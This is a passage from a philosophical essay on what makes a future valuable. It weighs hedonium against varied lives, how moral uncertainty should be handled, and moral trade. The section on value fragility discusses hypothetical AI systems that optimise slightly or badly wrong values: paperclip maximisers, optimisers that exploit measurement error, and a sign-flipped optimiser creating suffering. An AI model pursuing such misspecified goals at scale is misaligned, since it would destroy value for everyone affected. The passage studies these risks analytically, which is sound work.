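This is a good reason not to plan the future from any map drawn today. A seventeenth-century map of musical pleasures would not have included jazz. But the Saturation View does not require anyone to know the whole landscape now, and MacAskill could say that future people will discover it. The Institute's deeper claim is that value comes into being only as people live and argue, so there is no existing landscape to discover. Yet it also says that some futures are much better than others, so it needs some way to compare them.

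The Institute's argument also supports less variety than MacAskill wants. A trillion identical planets could each have a free society whose members disagree, experiment and change their minds. Even if the planets never made contact and the same discoveries happened on all of them, each would contain all the discovery that Humboldt and Mill hoped for. So the Institute's reasons favour variety within a society but not differences between societies that never meet. Someone could accept those reasons and still add up the value of separate societies, keeping separability between them.

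## Whether a small error in values would ruin the future

A civilisation could build one of the four futures by mistake. It might leave a single good out of its plans, or use a slightly wrong definition of pleasure, and then rearrange whole galaxies accordingly. Value fragility is the claim that intense optimization for slightly wrong values produces a future of little value. If the claim is true, an oversight could produce a tiled future even if nobody had decided that copies are best.

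### Three missing values

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless whatever steers it has inherited human values reliably and in detail. He thinks a good future would look like a galaxy full of strange beings with pleasures he could not understand. But the wish for a strange and wonderful universe is a human value. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would lack that value and would fill the universe with paperclips.

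Yudkowsky describes three minds, each of which has nearly all human values but lacks one:

- **Boredom.** The first mind finds a single highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time.
- **Contact with reality.** The second values the feelings people enjoy, but not the things those feelings are about. It feels that it has made discoveries, found love and helped friends, and has done none of these things.
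- **Consciousness.** The third makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

He claims that more than one omission would be enough on its own to destroy all value, though not that every omission would. He also does not expect an intelligent mind to notice its omission and repair it. A mind that does not value variety has no reason to start valuing it, just as a person who doesn't care about stamps has no reason to collect them.

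People will disagree about how bad these three futures are. Hedonists and most pluralists agree that a universe without consciousness contains nothing good. The value of contact with reality is more controversial, since 55% of Weijers's students recommended the experience machine to Boris and presumably did not think his life there would be worthless. The mind without boredom creates something close to Uniform Bliss, which a hedonist may consider the best future. Since this example looks like a disaster only to someone who already values variety, it can't show that variety is valuable.

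### How a good measure goes wrong

The usual argument for fragility is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for a high score on it. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains a version called extremal Goodhart. An imperfect measure can agree with the true one in ordinary cases but diverge from it when someone searches a much larger range of options for the highest score. If the agreement breaks down completely, the winning option is no better by the true measure than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is usually worthless.

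Humans find repetition boring, so more varied ordinary lives also tend to be more pleasant, and someone who maximised pleasure would usually get variety as well. If digital minds never got bored, maximising their pleasure would no longer tend to produce variety.

How much harm a faulty measure does depends on the errors in it. Suppose a planner always chooses the option with the highest score, where

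score = true value + error.

True values follow a bell curve around 0, with about two-thirds of them between −1 and 1. If the errors follow the same curve, the planner's choice from 100 options has a true value of about 1.8 on average, and its choice from a million options has a true value of about 3.4. A planner with a perfect measure would average about 4.9 from a million options, but choosing from more options still helps the planner with the faulty measure.

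Now suppose that 999 options in 1,000 have no error. The remaining one has an error of at least 1, and the probability that the error is larger than x is 1/x. If a planner has 100 options, there is a 90% chance that none of them has an error, in which case the planner picks the best option, with a true value of about 2.5. Among a million options, about 1,000 have errors, and the largest error is typically around 1,000. The planner picks the option with that error whatever its true value, which is close to 0 on average. This measure is better than the other one for small searches but useless for large ones.

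Statisticians call errors like these heavy-tailed, because extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the simplifying assumption that the errors are unrelated to the true goal. They find that this does not change the kind of effect when both the goal and the errors have light tails. For heavy-tailed errors, they construct an example in which optimizing the measure too far does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how strong optimization goes from useless to harmful as the errors become more heavy-tailed. In the worst case, the expected result worsens without limit.

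Nobody knows how heavy the tails are for descriptions of a good future. Carlsmith does not think the argument is airtight, and points out that its defenders need to say much more about when and why the two measures diverge.

### Ten goods and one omission

Yudkowsky argues that human values are complex, and a long list of goods offers many chances to leave something out. But the effect of an omission depends on how the goods combine, so complexity alone does not guarantee fragility.

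Suppose a civilisation divides one unit of resources among ten goods, and the amount of each good equals the resources spent on it. The best plan gives a tenth to each good, whether the value of the future is the product of the ten amounts or the sum of their square roots. An optimizer that leaves out one good will divide everything equally among the other nine. The product falls to zero, while the sum of square roots falls only from 3.16 to 3.00. The table adds two smaller errors, in which the other nine goods share whatever the neglected one loses.

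| Error | Loss if value is the product | Loss if value is the sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| One good gets nothing | 100% | 5% |
| One good gets a hundredth of its proper share | 97% | 4% |
| One good gets half its proper share | 19% | 0.5% |

Both formulas contain ten goods, so the number of goods cannot explain the difference. Greater complexity can make value less fragile. If the sum had a hundred goods instead of ten, omitting one from the optimizer's goal would lower the sum by only 0.5%. With ten goods, an optimizer that maximized only pleasure would still achieve 32% of the best possible sum.

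Some real values may multiply while others add. Consciousness seems to multiply the value of other goods, because without it nothing else has much value. Adventure seems only to add value, since a universe of contented people who never have adventures would still be worth a lot. The dispute over fragility is partly about which goods are like consciousness. Someone who finds Uniform Bliss worthless, rather than merely disappointing, treats variety as one of them.

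Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a more general result. They model an AI whose objective includes only some of the things people care about. All these things compete for resources, so if the AI's optimization converges, everything the objective leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. They note that this outcome need not be bad, but a second theorem gives conditions under which people end up arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted good must be able to fall very low.

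That theorem does not apply to the ten goods in the table because none of them can fall below zero. Suppose instead that amounts can be negative, as when friendship turns into enmity, and that an amount x of any good contributes 1 − e⁻ˣ. If zero is still the lowest level, leaving out one good reduces the total from 0.952 to 0.946. If the optimizer can lower the omitted good to −10 and move the ten units this frees to the others, the total falls to about −22,000.

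Leaving a bad thing out of an optimizer's values can be much worse than leaving out a good one. Hedonium resembles the case with a floor of zero, because it contains no friendship but also no enmity. Suffering resembles the case with no floor, because an optimizer that did not count pain as bad would have no reason to avoid it. It might create pain on a vast scale if minds in pain did useful work with fewer resources.

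*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects fragility to complexity more directly, by proving that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an approximate objective will cause a catastrophe unless an astronomical number of bits went into specifying the objective. But when value is a sum of square roots, a list of nine goods is enough to secure 95% of it, however capable the agent is. The theorem must therefore rely on assumptions that rule out such a sum, and critics of fragility can reject those assumptions.

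### Missing parts and small errors

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples all remove some component of human value entirely, so they show little about smaller errors. Grace compares the argument to calling human faces fragile because a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, but image generators that learn from photographs almost never do. Similarly, a person who writes down human values from memory might forget boredom, while a system that learns values from many examples would probably make smaller mistakes. Grace asks what a slight but catastrophic error would look like, and doubts that giving satisfaction a little too much weight relative to joy would be catastrophic.

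The table partly supports Grace. Even with the product, where omitting one good destroys all the value, giving a good half its proper share reduces the value by only 19%. But a 19% loss is still enormous if it affects every galaxy, and giving a good a hundredth of its proper share is nearly as bad as omitting it.

Critics also question the comparison with faces. An image generator produces typical faces, whereas an optimizer looks for whatever scores highest. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of a neural network, they often get meaningless noise. The highest-scoring happy life might be just as unrecognisable. Defenders of Grace's view reply that an agent with good values need not pick whatever scores highest. People want friends, but few want to meet the person who would most strongly trigger their sense of friendliness, and they might suspect that person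 of being a con artist.

Grace adds that human values span a range. People would probably still differ somewhat after long reflection, and even one person might reach different conclusions on different occasions. If an AI's values fell within that range, the result would be no worse in expectation than a future that other humans controlled. Grace accepts that this could still be a huge loss for someone whose ideal future is vastly better than a stranger's.

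### The kind of error and the kind of optimizer

Some AI researchers think that asking whether value is fragile is like asking whether a vase is fragile without saying how far it will fall or onto what. Fragility measures sensitivity, so to assess it, one has to specify a change in values and the process that will turn those values into a future.

The planner with a million options and a few large errors gets a true value close to 0 by choosing the option with the highest score. A milder planner, who picks at random from the top 1% of options, gets about 2.6 on average, since most of those options score high because they are good. Both planners use the same score with the same errors, so the difference comes from how they choose. With a perfect measure, the mild planner would get only about 2.7, while the planner who chooses the highest score would get 4.9.

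*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* includes a related result called Goldilocks' law. If an agent's capabilities are limited enough, some approximate objective will improve on the present, however little information people can convey about what they want. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, repeatedly revising the objective as people see the results leads to the best possible outcome, provided the AI leaves alone everything its current objective does not mention.

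People can revise their plans only if they can still act on what they learn. A civilisation that tried hedonium on one planet could inspect the result and change its plans. If it had already sent out self-copying probes at close to the speed of light, as in the shockwave Pearce describes, a correction might arrive too late or never. A mistaken theory could then ruin most of the reachable universe instead of one planet.

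Whether a set of values is only "slightly wrong" depends on how we measure the distance between sets of values. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky measures it in bytes. He imagines an exact definition of worthwhile happiness in 1,000 bytes and expects value to fall off rapidly as the definition mutates. Changing one byte could turn a plus sign into a minus sign, and so turn an optimizer for pleasure into an optimizer for pain. Grace measures distance by human concepts, and by that measure pleasure and pain are very far apart. Yudkowsky and Grace could each be right about the kind of error they have in mind.

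To judge how dangerous small errors in values are, it is useful to ask which errors a real designer or training process is likely to make, and how much worse each would make the future. The size of an error has to be measured separately from its effects. If two sets of values counted as close only when they led to similarly good futures, small errors would be harmless by definition. Two definitions of happiness that look alike to a person might be far apart in the way an AI represents them, and researchers do not know how to state the human measure of similarity precisely enough to check.

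### After AI models learned what people value

No computer could discuss ethics competently when Yudkowsky wrote his essay, but current AI models can explain why many people would find a universe of repeated bliss bleak. Barnett discussed what follows from this progress in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model. GPT-4 seemed to follow instructions and respect moral constraints fairly well, so people asked whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues should now expect it to be easier to give an AI good values. Barnett stresses that they had not claimed that AI systems would fail to understand human values. An AI could also understand a value without having it, just as an anthropologist can describe a taboo without feeling any reluctance to break it.

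Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concentrate on this difference in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which the economist Robin Hanson quotes and criticises in his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the link between what developers train an AI to do and the preferences it ends up with is complicated and perhaps impossible to predict. As an example, they say that someone who knew only how our ancestors evolved could not easily have predicted that humans would like ice cream or the artificial sweetener sucralose. They expect a mature AI to have strange preferences that bear little resemblance to anything nice. If so, its values would be very wrong rather than slightly wrong, and the future would be bad even if small errors in values did little harm. Their conclusion therefore depends less on the fragility of value than the 2009 essay's did.

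Hanson thinks the argument proves too much. Selection and culture will also change our human descendants, so the same reasoning implies that they will be joyless and will kill anyone weaker than themselves. He doubts that joy is rare among possible minds, that an AI's training reveals nothing about what it will later want, and that all influence over an AI has to come early. A commenter on his review replies that random changes to the blueprint of a car engine will almost certainly ruin it, but a knowledgeable engineer can change the design safely. This is a good answer if our descendants change their values deliberately and wisely, but a weaker one for unplanned cultural change, which has been altering human values for thousands of years. Most people think some of those changes were improvements, although they judge by the values the changes produced.

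Even an AI that learned human values perfectly and adopted them would not know whether to build hedonium, because humans disagree about it. Hedonists and believers in variety make similar choices in ordinary life because repetition is boring and friends are pleasant company, so more examples of those choices would do little to distinguish their theories. Their arguments about unusual cases would help more, but those arguments have not produced agreement.

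### Hedonists who ruin each other's futures

If small differences in values are disastrous, differences between humans should be disastrous too. Carlsmith observes that the extremal Goodhart argument applies to anyone's values. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with repeated bliss or with lives in experience machines. If they still thought so after reflection, on Yudkowsky's view they would be little better than an AI that wants paperclips.

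Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on how this could happen. Moral theories lead to the same conclusions about familiar cases, such as that charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, because people shaped the theories to fit those cases. Taken to extremes, the theories lead to very different futures. In Alexander's caricature, utilitarians would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while followers of religious morality would have everyone sing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Even among utilitarians, classical utilitarians would seek as much bliss as possible, while negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering, would be satisfied with an empty universe.

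Hedonists may also disagree about what pleasure is. Carlsmith imagines them splitting into groups with slightly different definitions, one wanting hedonium-1 and another hedonium-2, and asks whether each group would regard the other's universe as worthless.

The answer depends on how the definitions differ. Two hedonists who give slightly different weights to intensity and duration would rate each other's hedonium highly. Two who disagree about whether a pleasure must be noticed might not, since one could think the other's universe contains no pleasure. Suppose a thousand groups of hedonists, each with its own definition, divide the universe equally. If each rates the others' hedonium at 90% of its own, each will consider the result about 90% as good as having everything its own way. If each rates the others' hedonium at zero, each will think 99.9% of the universe is wasted. Either way, their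 disagreement would produce something rather like Varied Pleasures, even though none of them values variety.

Reflection might remove these differences, but that is a separate issue from fragility. Conflict is severe only if people's values still differ after reflection and the remaining differences favour very different futures. If two people converge on exactly the same values, fragility causes no trouble between them. Carlsmith calls the hope that most humans would converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". People who share a language and a biology may still resolve the tensions in their values differently, and they cannot correct a mistaken goal by experiment, as they could a mistaken belief about the weather.

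Taken to its limit, the argument implies that nobody can trust anyone else with the future, or even trust themselves after reading a moving book. Carlsmith rejects that conclusion and expects that a great many humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. This gives some reason to doubt the general argument from extremal Goodhart. If the argument fails for the differences in values between humans, its defenders have to explain how large a difference must be for it to hold. Carlsmith also notes that human societies rely partly on checks and balances that prevent anyone from optimizing the whole world alone, and have never relied on everyone having the same values.

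### A narrow target even for joyful futures

MacAskill argues that the Saturation View implies a different kind of fragility. In a follow-up to the draft for Forethought, he says that the best future is a very narrow target. A future could contain a wide diversity of lives, all of them utterly joyful, and still achieve a small fraction of the possible value if those lives were all human or derived from human ones. It would leave out the AI and alien forms of life that make up most of the landscape of types.

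The size of the loss depends on how much the civilisation can build. The earlier landscape has 10²⁴ separate types, each of which reaches half its maximum value at 10³⁶ happy beings. Suppose that human-derived lives cover a millionth of these types, and that every being is equally happy. The table compares a future that spreads its population evenly over the human-derived types with one that uses the whole landscape.

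| Population | Value of the human-derived future, compared with using every type |
|---|---|
| 10⁵² | about 99% |
| 10⁵⁴ | about 50% |
| 10⁵⁶ | about 1% |

Leaving out the other types loses almost no value at the smallest of these populations, because human-derived lives are still far from saturated. At the largest, the human region is nearly full, so most of the extra beings add very little value.

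This claim is much milder than Yudkowsky's argument that a future with the wrong values would contain almost nothing of worth. A human-derived future that achieves 1% of the possible value in the last row is still worth as much as about 10⁵⁴ happy beings whose lives lose nothing to saturation. Someone can consistently believe that losing such a future would be worth mourning and that a far better one was possible.

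The target is still narrow if variety has no value. On the total view, a future of human-like lives falls short of the best whenever some other arrangement of matter yields more welfare per unit of resources. In the invented totals for the four futures, Varied Lives achieves 45% of the value of Uniform Bliss. If hedonium were a million times as efficient at producing welfare as the best human-like life, a joyful human future would achieve at most a millionth of the possible value, and someone who holds the total view would have to count the rest as lost.

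## How to act when unsure which future is best

Hedonists, pluralists and believers in the Saturation View recommend different futures, and each may think that the others' preferred futures would waste most of the value that was possible. A civilisation might have to choose before anyone has settled the dispute. It would then face what philosophers call moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral theory is true rather than about facts.

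The simplest rule is to follow whichever theory seems most probable. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, object that this makes the answer depend on how finely we divide theories. Suppose a planner has 60% confidence in hedonism and 40% in pluralism, and so chooses hedonium. The planner then notices that hedonists define pleasure in two slightly different ways, and gives each version of hedonism 30%. Pluralism is now the most probable theory, although the planner's total confidence in hedonism is still 60%. The rule also ignores how much is at stake under each theory.

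MacAskill and colleagues defend a different rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness, C, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it according to a given theory. The planner multiplies it by p, the planner's credence (degree of belief) in that theory, and adds up the results:

expected choiceworthiness = p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ + p₃C₃ + …

People commonly treat uncertainty about facts this way. It makes sense to give moral claims probabilities too, even if moral truths could not have been otherwise. The thousandth digit of π could not have been otherwise either, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still be willing to pay up to ten cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the digit is 7. Some philosophers hold that people should do what the true theory recommends, whatever they believe, but Greaves and Ord (2017) point out in *Moral Uncertainty about Population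 Axiology* that this doesn't help someone who doesn't know which theory is true.

### When uncertainty favours a mixture

It is tempting to think that an uncertain planner should build some of everything, but expected choiceworthiness often recommends the opposite. Suppose a share x of all resources goes to hedonium and the rest to rich lives. The hedonist values this future at x and the pluralist at 1 − x. With 60% credence in hedonism, its expected value is

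0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x,

which is highest when everything goes to hedonium. With equal credence in the two theories, every split is worth exactly 0.5.

Adding more theories does not change this. Suppose there are ten equally likely candidates for the ideal state, as there might be if hedonists disagree about which pleasure is best, and only the right one has any value. Staking everything on one candidate gives a 10% chance of all the possible value, while dividing resources equally guarantees a tenth of it. The expected value is the same, so dividing only reduces the risk. If one candidate is even slightly more likely than the others, giving it everything maximizes expected value. Someone who dislikes risk for its own sake would still divide the resources. MacAskill and colleagues are open to giving risk extra weight, but only if we should do the same when uncertain about facts.

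A mixture can have a higher expected value if at least one theory gives diminishing value to extra resources. Suppose the hedonist still values the future at x, but the pluralist values it at √(1 − x), so that the first rich lives matter more than later ones. With equal credence, the expected value is

0.5x + 0.5√(1 − x).

Each extra unit of hedonium adds the same value for the hedonist, but the pluralist loses more with each unit as the region of rich lives shrinks. The gain and loss per unit are equal at x = 0.75, where the expected value is 0.375 + 0.25 = 0.625, compared with 0.5 for either extreme.

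The best split of resources depends heavily on one's credence in hedonism. Only about 0.3% of resources should go to rich lives if that credence is 90%, but all of them should if it is a third or less.

### Comparing what is at stake

This calculation assumes that the best hedonist future matters as much if hedonism is true as the best pluralist future does if pluralism is true. If we double all the pluralist's values, the best plan contains no hedonium. If we instead divide them by ten, the best plan gives rich lives only 0.25% of resources.

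It is hard to see what could determine the right scale for comparing moral views. Greaves and Ord compare four people whose average welfare is 50 with sixteen people whose average is 25. The smaller group is better by 25 on the average view, and the larger group is better by 200 on the total view. If we give the two views equal credence, the larger group seems better overall. But multiplying all the average view's values by a million would make the smaller group better overall, without changing how that view ranks any populations.

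One way to compare the two theories' values is to find a case on which they agree. For example, the total view and the soft version of the Saturation View give almost the same value to a happy life when few others resemble it, so we could treat those values as equal. However, such comparisons tend to let the total view dominate when populations are large. Greaves and Ord imagine a project to settle 100,000 planets that would lower everyone's present quality of life by 10% for a century. On their assumptions, the total view favours the project 100 million times as strongly as a view that counts only existing people opposes it, so a credence of slightly more than one in 100 million in the total view would justify going ahead.

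Whether the total view also dominates the dispute about variety depends on scale. Consider the earlier landscape of 10²⁴ types with a maximum value of 10⁶⁰, and suppose that varied beings are half as happy as copies. With 10⁵⁶ beings, copies are better by 5 × 10⁵⁵ on the total view, and variety is better by about the same amount on the Saturation View, so the planner should follow whichever theory is more probable. With 10⁶⁶ beings, copies are better by 5 × 10⁶⁵ on the total view, while variety can be better by at most 10⁶⁰ on the Saturation View. A planner who had to choose one future or the other should then choose copies, even if their credence in the total view were one in 400,000.

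Uncertainty can also change which mind a civilisation should copy. Greaves and Ord show that credence divided among several critical-level views works like credence in one view with an average critical level. If a planner has 40% credence in the total view, 10% in a critical level of 5, and the rest in theories nearly indifferent to adding people, they should act as if the critical level were 1. In the earlier example of digital minds, the best choice on the total view was vast numbers of minds at welfare level 0.1. With a critical level of 1, adding those minds would make the world worse, and the best welfare level would be about 2. So modest doubts about the value of adding barely worthwhile lives could rule out very mild hedonium without giving any reason for variety.

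Some readers will take the total view's dominance as a reason to reject expected choiceworthiness, and Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with them. Another response is to rescale the theories so that each has equal influence. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare several ways to do this. One makes the difference in value between the best and worst options the same for every theory. Another, which they tentatively prefer, equalises the variance of each theory's values, which is their average squared distance from the mean.

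The table applies both methods to the four futures, with equal credence in two theories. The hedonist's values are the invented totals used earlier, in billions. The pluralist also values variety, and the pluralist's values are invented scores out of 100. The last two columns show the average of the two theories' values after rescaling, and only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Future | Hedonist | Pluralist | Equal gaps | Equal variances |
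|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bliss | 1,000 | 0 | 0.500 | −0.01 |
| Varied Pleasures | 900 | 20 | 0.509 | 0.03 |
| Copied Lives | 500 | 80 | 0.445 | −0.08 |
| Varied Lives | 450 | 100 | 0.500 | 0.06 |

Equal gaps favour Varied Pleasures, while equal variances favour Varied Lives. Adding an option that nobody wants can reverse the order under equal gaps. If the planner could also leave the universe empty, and both theories scored that at 0, Varied Lives would get 0.725 and Varied Pleasures 0.55.

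Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out that one can avoid this by ignoring any option that is worse than some alternative on one theory and no better on the others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would instead fix the scale across all the choices a person might face. They show that rescaling for each choice separately can lead someone to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. But fixing the scale this way requires knowing what all those choices are and how likely each is, which nobody knows for a civilisation deciding what to do with galaxies.

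### Parliaments and bargains

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea that Bostrom proposed in 2006. The planner imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the planner's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, expecting the winner to be chosen by a lottery in which each option's chance equals its share of the votes.

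The lottery gives even a large majority a reason to compromise. Suppose 60 delegates are hedonists and 40 are pluralists. Without a deal, the hedonists have a 40% chance of getting no hedonium, so they would accept a plan that gives hedonium 90% of resources. The pluralists would accept it too if the remaining 10% gave them more than 40% of the value they could get from everything. To prevent an unpopular option from winning by luck, Newberry and Ord let the option with the most votes win. The delegates still believe there will be a lottery, which is possible only because they are imaginary.

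The parliament doesn't need a common scale of value, but its recommendations can be inconsistent. With three equally probable theories, one two-thirds majority might prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. Letting the delegates settle all of life's choices at once would remove the inconsistency, but nobody could work out the result.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the negotiation with a formula based on the work of the mathematician John Nash. For two theories, the planner chooses the option that maximises

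(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂.

Here u is the option's value according to each theory, p is the planner's credence in that theory, and d is the fallback, the value according to that theory if there is no agreement. The planner considers only options whose value is at least d under both theories. Multiplying all of one theory's values by a million doesn't change which option is chosen, so this method also doesn't need a common scale.

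In the square-root example, if credence is equal and both fallbacks are zero, the planner should maximise x√(1 − x). This gives x = 2/3, slightly less hedonium than the 0.75 that maximises expected choiceworthiness. Other fallbacks give quite different results.

| What happens without an agreement | Best share for hedonium |
|---|---|
| Neither theory gets anything | 67% |
| A coin toss decides which theory gets everything | 63% |
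| Half of all resources become hedonium and the rest go unused | 83% |
| Rich lives get a quarter of all resources and the rest go unused | 41% |

If a union and an employer fail to reach a deal, the fallback may be a strike. Theories in one person's mind have no such fallback, so the planner has to invent one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several, including a random choice of theory and the worst available result for each theory, but find none uniquely compelling.

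Another difficulty is that the formula treats sharing and gambling alike. If both theories value resources linearly and the fallbacks are zero, the formula recommends dividing resources in proportion to credence, which many people find attractive. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a version of bargaining that starts by giving each theory resources in that proportion, and *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (Happier Lives Institute) discusses a similar rule for charitable donations. But a weighted coin toss that gives one theory everything satisfies the formula equally well, because each theory's expected value is the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split a donation would be just as happy to toss a coin. Someone who wanted to divide the galaxies between hedonium and rich lives would probably object to the coin too.

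The formula can also give different results when the same decisions are taken separately and together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She can kill one person or let two die, and can give a million dollars to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. If she applies the formula to each choice separately, she should toss a coin for both. If she applies it to both together, she should refuse to kill and give the money to reducing extinction risk, because that follows each theory on the choice it treats as more important. Similarly, bargaining over one galaxy at a time could leave both sides worse off than planning for all the galaxies together.

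In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that expected choiceworthiness, with suitably rescaled theories, is better than bargaining. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they leave the question open.

### Pearce's divided universe

In the essay excerpted by Qualia Computing, Pearce describes a compromise that needs no formula. Hedonium would fill the reachable universe except for a small "island (or archipelago)" of minds living on gradients of bliss. Pearce considers this theoretically inelegant but practical. He thinks most opponents of utilitronium would not care what happens to matter outside their own world, and would probably shrug at a proposal to convert a rock on the far side of the Moon into it.

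The compromise is excellent if a pluralist can achieve 99% of the possible value with 1% of the resources, because the hedonist still gets 99% of the hedonium. If we treat the two maximums as equally important, the compromise has an expected value of 99% of the maximum, whatever the planner's credences. A future of only hedonium would be better only if the planner were more than 99% confident in hedonism.

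The best share of resources for varied lives changes if we compare the theories by their common ground instead. In the earlier case with 10⁶⁶ beings, giving varied lives 1% of resources would reduce value by 5 × 10⁶³ on the total view and increase it by at most 10⁶⁰ on the Saturation View. A planner with 10% credence in the total view and 90% in the Saturation View should give varied lives only about four millionths of the resources. But even that share would achieve two-thirds of the maximum value on the Saturation View.

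Pearce's compromise works much less well if the pluralist also needs vast resources. Under the square-root formula, 1% of resources yields only 10% of the possible value. Under the Saturation View, it yields only about 1% in a universe with 10⁵⁶ beings, because hardly any type is close to saturation. So a theory that is easy to satisfy in an enormous universe can be hard to satisfy in a smaller one.

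The compromise also fails if the pluralist thinks hedonium is bad. Someone who finds a universe of mindless bliss degrading might think it is as bad as a universe of rich lives is good. The island would then add 0.99 and the hedonium would subtract 0.99, so the whole would be no better than an empty universe.

Finally, some people care about the character of the universe as a whole. If 99% of minds feel the same warmth and the rest have experiences completely different from it and from one another, the order-2 similarity index is still only about 1.02, where the minimum is 1. So the island might satisfy someone who wanted certain wonderful lives to exist, but not someone who objected to endless repetition. Pearce's example of the rock doesn't address this objection, because nobody had other plans for the rock. Distant galaxies could have contained different civilisations, so a person might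 not care about the rock but still mind losing those civilisations.

### Why a hedge is not a varied future

In the draft for Forethought, MacAskill considers the suggestion that people like variety only as a hedge, because nobody knows what has value and a mixed future seems more likely to contain some of it. MacAskill agrees that hedging is sometimes wise, but finds Homogeneity worse than Variety even after accounting for this. A sceptic can answer that our habit of hedging influences us even when a thought experiment specifies exactly how well off everyone is.

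Hedging between moral theories and valuing variety for its own sake lead to different futures. A planner torn between hedonism and pluralism may want hedonium in one region and rich lives in another. Hedging gives the planner no reason to make the rich lives differ from one another, so copies of the best one would do. A planner hedging across ten theories might want ten regions, each as uniform as Copied Lives. Someone who values variety for its own sake would also want great differences within each region.

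The motives for mixing different kinds of lives also lead to different choices as the planner becomes more confident. Once the planner knows exactly how good each possible life is for the person living it, one who mixed lives only because of uncertainty about their welfare would build only the kind that yields the most welfare for the resources. A planner who values variety itself would keep mixing.

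However, a planner who is unsure whether variety has value can also hedge. In an earlier example, giving half of all resources to a slightly less efficient type lowered total welfare by only 0.05%. If there is a 10% chance that the added variety is worth as much as 1% of total welfare, its expected benefit is 0.1%, which exceeds the loss and makes the mixture worthwhile. Even someone who thinks variety is probably worthless could therefore have a good reason to include some when doing so lowers welfare only slightly.

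### Trade between people who disagree

If a civilisation contains many groups, each confident in its own theory, they can engage in moral trade, which Ord's *Moral Trade* describes as an exchange that both sides think makes the world better or helps them meet their moral obligations. In an example from Effective Altruism Concepts' *Moral trade*, Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Greg gives 1% of his income to a charity that fights poverty. Paul cares more about poverty and Greg cares more about animals, so both prefer the result.

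Groups with different ideals for the universe could gain in a similar way if they wanted different parts of it. Suppose 100 galaxies are close enough to exchange messages and 100 are isolated, and hedonists and pluralists each own half of both kinds. Hedonium works equally well anywhere, so the hedonists value every galaxy at 1. The pluralists want a civilisation whose members can talk to one another, so they value the connected galaxies at 1 and the isolated ones at 0.2. At first, the hedonists have 100 units of value and the pluralists have 60. If the pluralists trade all 50 of their isolated galaxies for 40 connected ones, the hedonists end up with 110 and the pluralists with 90.

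Trade would not help if both groups wanted the same galaxies equally badly, or if the pluralists thought hedonium was terrible wherever it was. It also gives nothing to theories whose supporters have no resources, whereas a moral parliament gives weight to every theory the planner finds plausible.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *Convergence and Compromise* that a mostly great future is most likely to arise through partial agreement about ethics combined with trade or compromise. Threats are a serious danger to this route. A group that cares about suffering might give up many galaxies to stop a ruthless rival from filling one with dolorium. The rival could profit from making this threat even if it had no moral views. If the group refused and the rival carried out the threat, the result might be worse than no trade.

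MacAskill suggests in his follow-up for Forethought that variety could be a moral public good. To see how, suppose a thousand groups each choose a way of life. The best one is worth 100 to any group that adopts it, but each group could instead adopt a distinctive alternative worth 99. Each distinctive way of life also adds 0.01 to how good every group considers the world.

A group that chooses a distinctive life gives up 1 and gains only 0.01, so every group chooses the best life and ends up with 100. If they all agreed to be distinctive, each would have 99 + 10 = 109. But each group would do slightly better by breaking the agreement while all the others kept it. The groups therefore need a way to enforce it, as neighbours do when everyone wants a sea wall but each would prefer not to pay for it. They also have to decide which group will choose which life, because two groups that choose the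 same alternative add less variety.

### Waiting before an irreversible choice

A civilisation that isn't sure what to build can also wait. Suppose a planner has equal credence in hedonism and pluralism, both theories value resources linearly, and each considers the other's future worthless. Acting now achieves half the possible value on average. If waiting gives a 10% chance of discovering which theory is true, the expected value rises to

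0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it uses less than about 9% of the resources. If the planner's credence in hedonism were 90% and further study could lower it only to 70%, waiting would have no value on these assumptions, because the planner would choose hedonium either way.

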